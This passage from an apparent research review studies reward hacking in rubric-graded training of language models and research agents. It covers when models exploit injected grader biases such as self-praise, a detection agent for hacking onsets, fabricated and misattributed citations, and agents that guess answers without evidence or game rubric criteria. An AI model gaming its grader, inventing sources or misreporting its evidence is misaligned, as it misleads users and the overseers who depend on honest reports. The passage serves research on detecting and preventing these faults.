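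| Dataset | Rewarded behaviour | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring closings (tone) | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" (lexical) | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" (lexical) | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure (format) | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
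| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Rigid structure (format) | none | – |
| VerInstruct | Reassuring closings (tone) | none | – |

Their explanation is that the model learns a shortcut sooner when the shortcut already tends to appear in good answers. The odds ratio measures this tendency by dividing the odds of the behaviour in successful answers, those with an unbiased score above 0.5, by its odds in unsuccessful ones. For example, if 20% of successful answers contained self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 32% of unsuccessful ones did (odds of 0.47), the ratio would be 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the model has to move away from its good answers to earn the bonus, which should take longer. Within each dataset, hacking did start later in the runs with lower ratios.

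But this evidence comes from only three runs per dataset, and the ratio depends on which steps are included. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the format bias on VerInstruct and 0.78 for "feel free" on HealthBench, yet the model took 210 steps longer to adopt the format bias.

The ratio also doesn't account for how common the behaviour is. A bonus can't reinforce a behaviour that appears in none of the sampled answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two runs without an onset. Evidence from coding tasks partly supports them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that sampling more answers per question can make hacking start earlier, as one would expect if the model first has to find the shortcut by chance. But it also found that a model that hacks more often before training does not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

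The onset also varies by chance between repeats of the same recipe, as Deng and colleagues found across 325 training runs. Even the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 23.5% on average. CHERRL's onsets appear to come from single runs, so the difference between steps 68 and 91 may be due to chance, though the difference between 91 and 460 is much harder to explain that way.

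### How fast the behaviour spreads

Exploitability is how quickly the model's use of a shortcut increases once the shortcut has emerged in training. In five of the six runs with an onset, the rate of the behaviour rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, whose three-part structure took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence. By comparison, "Feel free" went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

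Wang and colleagues think the format is harder for a small model to write. They directly asked Qwen3-4B for each behaviour 300 times. It produced the lexical pattern every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. Their tests of the bonus size fit this explanation, since the format bias still took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% with a bonus of 1.0 instead of 0.3.

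Ability probably doesn't fully explain why the model picked up this bias slowly. It could produce the structure two times out of three on request, yet prevalence had reached only 30% by step 311. And because only one bias was slow, it is hard to rule out that something else about that run was responsible.

### Is an added bias easier to find than a natural one?

A biased run and its control differ only in the bonus, so the bonus is the likely cause of the self-praise and the lost quality. The cause is harder to identify in an ordinary run with no added bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions in such a run. A stronger grader's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising. The researchers had to guess from the disputed criteria what the model was exploiting.

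CHERRL may make hacking too easy, because its bonus is large and applies to every question. In the ankle rubric from RubricHub, a grader that wrongly credits "dependent rubor" adds only 10 of 228 points, or about 0.04. Under the standard GRPO formula, a bonus of 0.5 raises the advantage of a shortcut answer by 2.0 relative to the others, while a bonus of 0.04 raises it by 0.2. These figures assume that the unbiased scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that one answer in ten uses the shortcut, regardless of quality.

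Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus and found that larger bonuses led to earlier onsets. The onset for "feel free" came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the onsets were at steps 316, 301 and 262. They tested no bonus below 0.3, which is far larger than the weight of most single criteria.

Two of the eight biases went unused despite the 0.5 bonus, so a large reward does not guarantee that a model will learn to exploit a bias. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a clearer case from maths training, where the grader was built to accept any answer without the usual box around the final result. One model was exploiting this flaw by step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned credit. Another starting model produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. This fits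 the view in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that reward hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward.

Self-praise is also a realistic bias to test. It was the slowest to be learned in CHERRL, but the model in *OPD Before RL* started claiming to meet the rubric even though it got no bonus for the claim. It may have learned this partly from the answers it had imitated, although Wang, Shi and colleagues had told the larger model that wrote those answers not to mention the rubric or the scoring.

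The training step at which hacking began in CHERRL is not a reliable forecast for an ordinary grader, whose biases are usually smaller and less consistent. Comparisons between CHERRL's biases are more useful because each carried the same bonus.

### Finding the onset in a training log

A developer running ordinary training has no unbiased score to subtract. Wang and colleagues therefore built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) that uses only the step number, prompt, answer, total score and rubric from the training log. It can't see the bonus or the name of the bias.

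The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it appears at steps in between, and then narrows the search. In one attempt at the "feel free" run, it noticed the phrase, measured how often it appeared across the log, checked the steps around the rise, and reported step 91 as the onset, which matches the reference.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models. They also tried a simple monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. These are the errors summed over the six runs, with the average cost per run measured on four of them:

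| Detector | Distance from onset (steps) | Distance outside the range (steps) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor | 217, with three runs missed | 172, with three runs missed | $0.003 |

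RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of that error came from the gradual format run, where its estimate still fell within the range. Much of the baselines' error came from a few large misses. For example, Opus's estimate of the format onset was 180 steps too early, and Haiku's estimate for one of the self-praise runs was 302 steps too early.

The fairest comparison is between the two detectors that use Qwen3.5-plus, where RHDA's search procedure clearly helped. Unlike Claude Code, RHDA also had analysis tools for spotting known kinds of shortcut. RHDA costs less than the Claude models mostly because it runs on a cheaper model.

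The agent was better at identifying when a shortcut began than what the shortcut was. It labelled the "feel free" run "length inflation", even though it cited that phrase as evidence, and it described the reassuring closings as "meta-commentary padding". All six test runs contained hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. An earlier version with a different model looked mainly at the first and last steps of the "empower" run and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

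A reader could also spot every shortcut in these tests from the wording of the answers, but could not spot an invented figure in a research report that way.

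## Invented and misattributed citations

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it also makes the claim look already checked. Suppose the report for the city council puts the lifetime cost of an electric bus at $1.1 million and cites a transport agency's study. A grader that reads only the report can't tell whether the agent invented the study, so it will give the sentence the same score either way. If the rubric also gives credit for citing sources, a figure with an invented citation scores higher than an uncited figure, and both score higher than admitting that the agent found no figure.

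A grader can catch invented citations by opening the sources, but with eight reports per question and 40 citations in each, it would have to check 320 citations for every training question. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, argues that most training and evaluation systems skip the check for this reason, and that training may therefore push models towards inventing sources.

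### Four kinds of fault

An invented source is only one of the ways in which a report's evidence can fail:

| Fault | Example from the bus report | What a grader needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Cites a study that does not exist | A search for the study |
| Misattributed claim | Cites a real study for a cost of $1.1 million, but the study gives $1.4 million | The text of the study |
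| Unsourced claim | Gives the cost without a citation | Only the report |
| Omitted fact | Leaves out the loss of range in winter, which the agent had read about | A criterion that requires the fact, or the agent's search results |

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, gives real examples of two of these faults. One report stated that the UK's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly stated that Synopsys acquired Ansys for $35 billion, but its link led to no page. The evaluators found no trace of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and concluded that it had never existed. The archive doesn't hold every page, so the missing record is strong evidence rather than proof.

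A true claim can have a false source, as in the Synopsys case, or no source at all. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) measured how often answers to financial questions contain true claims with no source. Its auditor first checks whether the record of the agent's work supports a claim. If the record is insufficient or contradictory, the auditor looks for outside evidence, and it counts the claim as hallucinated only if that evidence refutes it. If the auditor had counted every claim the record didn't support as hallucinated, between 43% and 91% of the claims it flagged would have been false alarms, because outside evidence confirmed them.

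The council's advisers added a negative criterion to their rubric, "gives a figure that no cited source supports". It lowers the score for any unsupported figure, whether true or false. That is reasonable if the aim is a report that readers can check, but the number of penalties would be a poor estimate of the number of false statements.

Omission is harder to judge, because every report has to leave things out. *DRBench Pro* (2026) separates facts that an agent never found from facts that it found and then dropped. Across seven language models and 24 research tasks, the final reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the rubric items that the retrieved material had fully covered. More searching would not fix these failures, because the agent had already found the material it needed.

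Rewarding an agent for including more facts creates a different problem, because the agent can score well by extracting entire documents. *DRBench* (2025), a test of research for businesses, first measured how many of the required facts each report contained, and several agents scored close to 100% this way. It then set a limit of five more facts than the number required. Shao and colleagues also had to deal with word-for-word copying when training DR Tulu.

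### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi's experiment is about invented sources, but its models were not deep research agents. They had no search tool and wrote ordinary answers from memory.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third call for well-known works, and another third for real but obscure ones, such as academic papers with 2 to 49 citations. The rest cannot be answered because they ask about works that do not exist. Naboulsi confirmed this by searching several databases for similar titles.

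The main analysis uses twelve models, from three families at four stages of training. Two families start from Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and the third from OLMo 2 (13 billion). The first stage is the base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. In the second stage, the model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and in the third, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimization). The fourth stage is the released model, which for the Llama families has also had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

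Each model answered every question under four prompts:

- The neutral prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt also asked for at least two academic citations.
- The abstention prompt told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.
- The length-matched prompt asked for a thorough answer, about as long as the citation prompt would produce, without mentioning sources.

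This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the databases did not confirm. An answer counts as fabricated if at least one of its citations is invented, so an answer with no citations counts as not fabricated.

The citation prompt had opposite effects on base and post-trained models. Naboulsi later added three more models and repeated the analysis:

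| Models | Fabricated, neutral prompt | Fabricated, citation prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (twelve-model analysis) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained (twelve-model analysis) | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base (fifteen-model analysis) | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained (fifteen-model analysis) | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The difference between the two changes, called the interaction, is 47.8 points on twelve models and 41.5 on fifteen (calculated before rounding). It appeared in law, academic research and medicine.

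The low rates for base models reflect how rarely these models cited anything, not honesty. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the released version. In one of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, the fabrication rate instead rose from 47.8% to 71.7% under the citation prompt, much as in a post-trained model, and Naboulsi could not explain why. The increase in post-trained models is therefore a firmer finding than the decrease in base models.

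Asking for sources might increase fabrication only because it makes answers longer, which leaves more room for citations. The length-matched prompt tests this. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of answers under that prompt, compared with 73.8% under the citation prompt, a gap of 28.4 points before rounding. Length explains some of the increase over the neutral prompt, but most of it came from asking for citations.

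Each extra citation also gives a model another chance to invent one. If each citation had an independent 50% chance of being invented, half of all answers with one citation would count as fabricated, and three quarters of those with two. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-model analysis for the number of citations, the interaction shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. Part of the effect therefore arises because post-trained models cite more when asked.

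The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand and found that the automated check had caught 78% of the invented ones. Of the sampled citations that the reviewing model had labelled invented, 80% were in fact invented. Of 20 sampled citations that the databases had confirmed, only 12 were correct, so the reviewing model rechecked 6,852 of the confirmed citations. Without that correction, the interaction is 33.5 points on twelve models and 28.9 on fifteen, and the gap between the citation and length-matched prompts is 12.6. No second person checked the hand labels.

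The study also provides no evidence about misattribution. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the reviewing model never labeled a citation that way.

### Reward hacking or following instructions?

On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. Across fifteen models, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

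Most of the increase had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and in the twelve-model analysis the two later stages were indistinguishable from each other. Reward hacking does not easily explain this, because no grader scores the model's attempts during supervised fine-tuning, so there is no reward to exploit. The fine-tuning examples could still pass on habits that other models had learned from rewards, but the experiment did not examine where the examples came from.

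Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered the more specific prediction that, if training rewards answers that look well sourced, fabrication would rise most on questions about obscure papers, where a real source exists and the incentive to supply one is strongest. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure paper and cannot recall one that doesn't exist, so both kinds of question should be about equally hard. If inability alone explained fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both.

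Neither analysis found the larger increase in fabrication on obscure questions that Naboulsi had predicted. In the twelve-model analysis, the odds of fabrication rose by a factor of 2.41 with each stage of training, and the additional factor for obscure questions was 1.09, too close to 1 to count as a difference. That analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. The fifteen-model analysis had an 83% chance, and its additional factor was 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction. The second result is reasonable evidence that post-training raises fabrication broadly rather than concentrating it on obscure questions.

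In another test, Naboulsi built a simple preference model to check whether a careless grader would prefer the post-trained models' answers. The model used only four features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors and the venues looked. It had no information about whether the sources existed. After training on answers from the Llama families, it scored the released OLMo 2 model's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs.

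Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both reports in a pair had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. Such a grader would reward more citations, but there is no evidence that scholarly-looking details would fool it. The preference model is only a stand-in, though, and none of the tested models trained on its scores.

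Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models invent more sources when asked for them, and a grader that counted citations would favour their answers. The study uses Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, but Naboulsi never observed or changed the reward used to train these models.

Instruction-following could explain the same data. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model told to give two citations that remembers none and cannot search must either disobey or invent them. Base models are worse at following instructions, so they mostly leave the citations out. The length-matched prompt rules out length as the cause, but not instruction-following. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, for example one that counts citations and one that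 checks whether they exist.

Training with search tools might make models invent more references when the tools are missing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The models released in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, cited far more than their 2025 predecessors. The number of invented references per answer rose in all four pairs of older and newer models, and several-fold in three of them, although the share of references that were invented did not always increase. The researchers hypothesize that the newer models learned to cite while they had a search tool and kept the habit without it, but the newer models also differ in size, data and other training.

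### Agents that can search

An agent with a search tool can look for a real source instead of disobeying or inventing one. Naboulsi leaves experiments with search to future work but cites a 2025 finding by Magesh and colleagues that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a database of court cases before answering.

Audits of deep research agents find similar citation problems. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, between 10% and 20% of claims could not be verified from the cited sources. *DeepTRACE*, which audits AI search engines as well as deep research agents, reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% depending on the system. The two audits use different questions and definitions, so their figures don't show which group of agents is worse.

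Agents also still invent sources. *ReportBench* (2025), which has agents write academic surveys, found a made-up link in a report from Gemini 2.5 Pro and reports by other agents that misstated their sources. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, a team at the electronics company Oppo analysed about 1,000 reports and attributed nearly 20% of the errors to invented content. One report gave an investment fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, a figure that is not public.

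None of these audits shows that a reward caused the errors. They examine agents that have already been trained, and an agent can misread a date without any incentive to do so. They do show that errors a grader would miss if it read only the report are common enough for training to reinforce.

Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that weak or misleading links between claims and evidence are now a greater risk than isolated factual errors. In their view, readers of an automated report spend most of their effort tracing which passage supports which sentence. Their proposed standard therefore measures whether claims have sound sources, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes.

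### Checking a report claim by claim

An auditor has to check individual claims rather than whole reports to find these faults. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise their reports, follows the usual procedure. One language model extracts the claims and their links. A program fetches each linked page, and a second model summarizes it to save money. A third model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.

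The study then calculates two percentages. Citation faithfulness is the share of linked claims that their sources support, and claim groundedness is the share of all claims in the report that cited sources support. Suppose the bus report makes 40 claims, cites sources for 20 of them, and the sources support 18. Its faithfulness is 90%, but its groundedness is 45%. A reward based on faithfulness alone would be easy to exploit, because the agent could raise its score by removing the links from its most doubtful claims.

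Groundedness closes that gap but does not penalize omission. An agent could score 100% by writing three safe sentences, each with a good source. A reward that covers all four faults must therefore measure whether the report includes the necessary facts, as well as check the claims it makes.

CLAIMPROBE, an August 2026 audit of deep research reports, also splits reports into claims and uses four measures to cover both problems. Its main finding is that a report's rubric score can stay stable even when the report misattributes claims and omits evidence. Rubric omission would produce this kind of failure.

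Claim-level checks can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Without help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the claims correctly. Human labels are therefore an unreliable standard for judging an automated checker, unless the experts get help or several of them review each claim.

Language models can also wrongly penalize an agent when they grade its report. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests how well models judge research reports. In that test, 7.7% of the classified errors came from gaps in the judge's knowledge, including cases in which it penalized true facts as fabricated. Training an agent with such a judge could teach it to leave out correct information that the judge does not know, such as a recent fall in battery prices. Giving the judge the source text reduces its need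 to rely on memory.

Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to tell invented citations from real ones without opening the sources, using the internal activations at each citation in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, a post-trained Llama model. On new questions, it scored 0.886, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The 0.886 score does not show that the model represents a citation as false, and Naboulsi did not test whether the classifier would still work if training rewarded the model for avoiding detection.

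Developers can also reduce the faults by changing how an agent turns its evidence into a report, while leaving the reward unchanged. CLAIMWRITER, the writing procedure that accompanies CLAIMPROBE, lowered hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised the recall of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Recall rose, so the procedure did not reduce errors simply by writing less.

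## Rewarding the chain of evidence and not only the answer

An agent trained on short factual questions can earn the full reward without finding the evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a deep search agent, which looks for one fact and explains its answer with links. The agent has to find out who took over a certain road in the early 1970s, and it must identify the road by following a chain of clues. The chain starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations, one of them a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse". The hospital leads to a city of stone buildings that was once a capital, the city to a bus depot, the depot to a major highway, and the highway to the road, which is a scenic one beside an international river.

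The agent correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", but it had confirmed only the end of the chain, about the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario. It never identified the city, which is Kingston. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul in its reasoning, then left the city out of its explanation. A reward for correctness gives this attempt 1, the same as an attempt that confirms every clue.

The habit led to a wrong answer on a harder question. An agent with the same training had to find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel. It failed to identify the spy, picked an American novelist who writes about espionage, and answered "American", but the journalist was Australian. If the journalist had been American, the guess would have counted as correct.

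### How often right answers lack evidence

A correctness reward also gives an agent no reason to admit that it found nothing, because it gets 0 for either an admission or a wrong answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward and tested it on questions after deleting the evidence. Within 100 training steps, the share of these questions that the model declined to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

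Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, measured how often an agent names the right answer before any search result contains it. They tested several question collections. On *DeepDive* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues used for training, a large Qwen3.5 model named the answer early in 7.4% of its successful attempts. That figure excludes shortcuts like the one in the road question, where the agent found a page with the answer but skipped most of the clues leading to it.

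Rates on other tasks vary widely. In *DataTrace* (2026), where agents trace faults in data systems, the rate of right answers reached with less than half the evidence was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 25% for GPT-5. In *AGORA* (2026), which tests reasoning over workplace documents, a manual check of 413 correct answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found none that skipped the intended reasoning.

### Splitting a question into criteria

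Zhang and colleagues call their remedy Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR). Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with a placeholder for each thing the agent has to find, including E0 for the answer. The model writes this rubric without searching, but it takes the content from the question, so the rubric depends much less on the model's memory than other closed-book rubrics do.

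Here is one way to split the road question. The first column of verdicts is for the shortcut answer above. The second is for the answer of an agent trained with CaRR, assuming its cited pages support every fact.

| | Criterion | Shortcut answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1 raises money for three health organizations, including E2 | not met | met |
| 2 | The name of E2 suggests "God's guesthouse" | not met | met |
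| 3 | E2 moved to the site of a former religious college in E3 | not met | met |
| 4 | E3 is known for its stone buildings after a major fire | not met | met |
| 5 | E3 was once a country's capital | not met | met |
| 6 | Public transit in E3 serves a royal military school, E4 | not met | met |
| 7 | Public transit in E3 connects to an intercity bus depot, E5 | not met | met |
| 8 | E5 gives access to a major east–west highway, E6 | not met | met |
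| 9 | A scenic part of E6 beside an international river became a separate road, E7 | met | met |
| 10 | Oversight of E7 passed to E0 in the early 1970s | met | met |
| | **Rubric score** | **2/10 = 0.2** | **10/10 = 1.0** |

A criterion has to pass three checks:

1. **Names.** The training grader reads the final response and notes the name it gives for each placeholder. If the response leaves any placeholder in a criterion unnamed, the criterion fails. The shortcut answer never names the hospital, the city or the depot, so the first eight criteria fail here.
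2. **Citations.** A program collects the text of the cited pages from the record of the agent's session. The grader then decides whether that text fully supports each remaining criterion, with the names filled in. An invented link adds no text. The program takes at most 20 pages, so that the agent can't gain by citing a huge number of them.
3. **Connections.** A program starts from the answer and moves between criteria that share a named entity. It discards any criterion it cannot reach.

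The third check stops an agent from collecting unrelated facts. If the agent named the Hôtel-Dieu in Paris as the hospital, a cited page could confirm what the name means, but nothing would connect a Paris hospital to a road in Ontario. The check can also be harsh. An agent that confirmed everything about Kingston but didn't name the bus depot would score 0.2, the same as the shortcut answer, because only the depot connects the city to the highway.

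The citation check has two gaps. The grader pools all the cited pages, so it doesn't penalize a link beside the wrong sentence if another cited page supports the criterion. It also checks only the facts in the rubric, so a false detail elsewhere in the explanation doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

### Combining the rubric with correctness

The modified training method, Citation-aware GRPO (C-GRPO), adds the rubric score only when the answer is right:

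$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\,O_i\,\frac{S_i}{\max_j S_j}$$

For attempt *i*, $O_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and $S_i$ is the rubric score. Dividing by the highest rubric score in the group puts all questions on the same scale. The weight α is 0.3 in the main experiments. The full answer to the road question earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.00, the shortcut answer earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and a wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent documents it.

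If these two correct answers form a group, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal because both receive a reward of 1. C-GRPO gives the full answer an advantage of +1 and the shortcut −1.

With more failures in the group, the method favours the full answer but does not discourage the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues sample eight attempts per question. If one gives the full answer, three take the shortcut and four are wrong, the full answer gets an advantage of 1.42, the shortcuts 0.84 and the wrong answers −0.98. With a reward for correctness alone, all four correct answers would get an advantage of 1. Training still reinforces the shortcut, only less strongly, and the same holds for any group of eight with at least two wrong answers. If every attempt takes the same shortcut, they all have the highest rubric score in the group, so each correct one gets the full reward of 1.00.

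*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its method, E-GRPO, gives wrong answers partial credit for the intermediate names the agent found, because a nearly correct attempt is more useful for training than a complete failure. E-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in the paper's own tests. But when Zhang and colleagues extended the CaRR score to wrong answers, their smaller model ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. They explain that in a group with few correct answers, a well-documented wrong answer can get a positive advantage.

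### Test scores

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned both on 832 search sessions by a larger model, GLM-4.6, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on 2,234 *DeepDive* questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored both parts of the reward during training, and GPT-5-Chat graded the test answers.

The tests were BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and the text-only part of GAIA. Agents could use 64,000 tokens per question in training, and either 64,000 or 128,000 in the tests. These are averages over the four tests:

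| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then GRPO (correctness only) | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Then E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| Then C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers helped at the 64,000-token limit, but at 128,000 tokens both models did slightly worse than they had before that training. C-GRPO improved both models at both limits.

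Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 4B model's training and tested the resulting models with 128,000 tokens. Without the names check, the average score fell from 36.6 to 34.3. Without the connections check, it fell to 31.9. They report that the agent then learned to hack the rubric by finding facts that fitted isolated criteria but had nothing to do with the answer, though they do not count how often it did so. A rubric weight of 0.1 gave an average of 30.8 and a weight of 0.5 gave 32.4, so the benefit depends on the weight.

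The improvement did not appear in a second team's experiment. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model on its own set of 2,600 questions, with GPT-5.1 as the grader. Across three of the same tests, ordinary GRPO scored 24.1 and C-GRPO 23.6. The new questions may have left less room for shortcuts, or the gap in the original experiment may be partly due to chance, since each setting there appears to have been trained only once.

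Like ordinary GRPO, C-GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, which Xu and colleagues consider a weakness. In their data, 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts found none of the evidence the question required. Their method traces each supporting page to the step that first found it. It then increases that step's advantage by up to 10% in attempts that training reinforces and reduces its penalty by up to 10% in the others. Adding this to C-GRPO raised the score from 23.6 to 26.0.

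### Did the agents take fewer shortcuts?

A higher test score doesn't show that an agent takes fewer shortcuts, because it may simply have become better at finding answers. The most direct evidence comes from a set of BrowseComp questions on which Zhang and colleagues compared the 30B models. They generated rubrics for these questions and counted, per question, how many pages each agent cited and how many criteria passed each check:

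| Average per question | Imitation only | Then GRPO | Then C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Criteria with everything named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Also supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Also connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| All criteria | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Correctness-only training made the explanations less complete, as one would expect if the agent was learning shortcuts. C-GRPO made them more complete, although they still failed about half of the criteria. But nobody counted how many answers were guesses. The table also uses the same kind of score that C-GRPO trains on, so scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the agent had only learned to write explanations that suit the grader.

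The number of tool calls is weaker evidence. It eventually declined under GRPO, while under C-GRPO it kept rising after an early dip. Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a shift towards shortcuts. Correctness-only training may not be the only cause, because attempts that exceeded the token limit earned 0, which also favours short searches. *DeepDive* reports that reinforcement learning made its 32-billion-parameter agent search more deeply.

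Even a showcase answer can be incomplete. The agent trained with C-GRPO solved the spy question after 54 rounds, naming the Soviet officer Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and the Australian journalist Godfrey Blunden. Zhang and colleagues describe the question as fully solved, but the agent didn't support the clue that the spy's child pleaded not guilty when charged. It repeated the clue in a heading and then explained only the daughter's arrest and sentence.

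Skipping a clue may also not always be a fault. In the formal framework of Deng, Chen and colleagues, a careful agent may stop as soon as the clues it has verified leave only one possible answer. CaRR penalizes this agent as much as one that guessed. For a puzzle, checking the remaining clues wastes effort. But readers of a research report usually want every part of the question answered, so the stricter standard makes more sense there.

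Deng, Chen and colleagues reduce shortcuts by changing the questions instead of the reward. They choose obscure subjects, spread the evidence over several sources, and replace searchable names and dates with vaguer descriptions. To test the effect, they trained one model to imitate 3,000 search sessions on their questions and another to imitate 3,000 on existing questions, with the same average number of searches. The first model scored 63.9 on BrowseComp and the second 60.7.

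With their full collection and no reinforcement learning, the 30B base model that Zhang and colleagues had used scored 77.2 on BrowseComp, compared with 24.8 under C-GRPO. Much of that gap may come from a newer teacher model and from letting the agent restart when it ran out of context. Even so, C-GRPO's absolute scores are out of date, and the comparison between rewards is more useful.

### From short answers to reports

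Zhang and colleagues also had their agents, without further training, write reports for DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level research tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports. The 30B model scored 37.5 after imitation, 39.3 after GRPO and 42.0 after C-GRPO. The 4B model scored 33.8, 34.8 and 37.5, respectively.

In the 30B model, the lead over GRPO was largest for insight and comprehensiveness, at about 4 points each, and was less than 2 points for instruction following and readability. None of these four grades measures whether sources support the claims, so the results suggest that practice on well-documented short answers helps with report writing, but they don't show that the reports had better evidence.

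The check on the training grader is also limited. The researchers reviewed its verdicts on ten attempts by the 30B model and found that it judged 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 criteria correctly. All ten attempts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so it could not yet have learned the grader's mistakes, as the medical models of Mahmoud and colleagues did under a weak grader. A similar check on attempts from the end of C-GRPO training would better show whether the agent had exploited its grader.

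There are still good reasons to trust these criteria more than those for an open report. The question states every requirement, so a model that splits it into criteria has little room to invent or omit any. Each criterion is a single fact that a grader can look up in a page. The known answer also limits the damage from a bad criterion or careless grading. An agent that completely fools the grader still earns nothing unless its answer is right, and the rubric controls at most 0.3 of the reward.

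Reports lack these protections. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not carry over directly to training on open questions, where some requirements go unstated. For example, splitting the city council's question about electric buses would not produce criteria about lifetime costs, winter range or charging equipment. A person or a model has to decide that those matter, and if they choose poorly, there is no correct answer to check the report against before giving the reward.

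## Rubrics that change during training: DR Tulu

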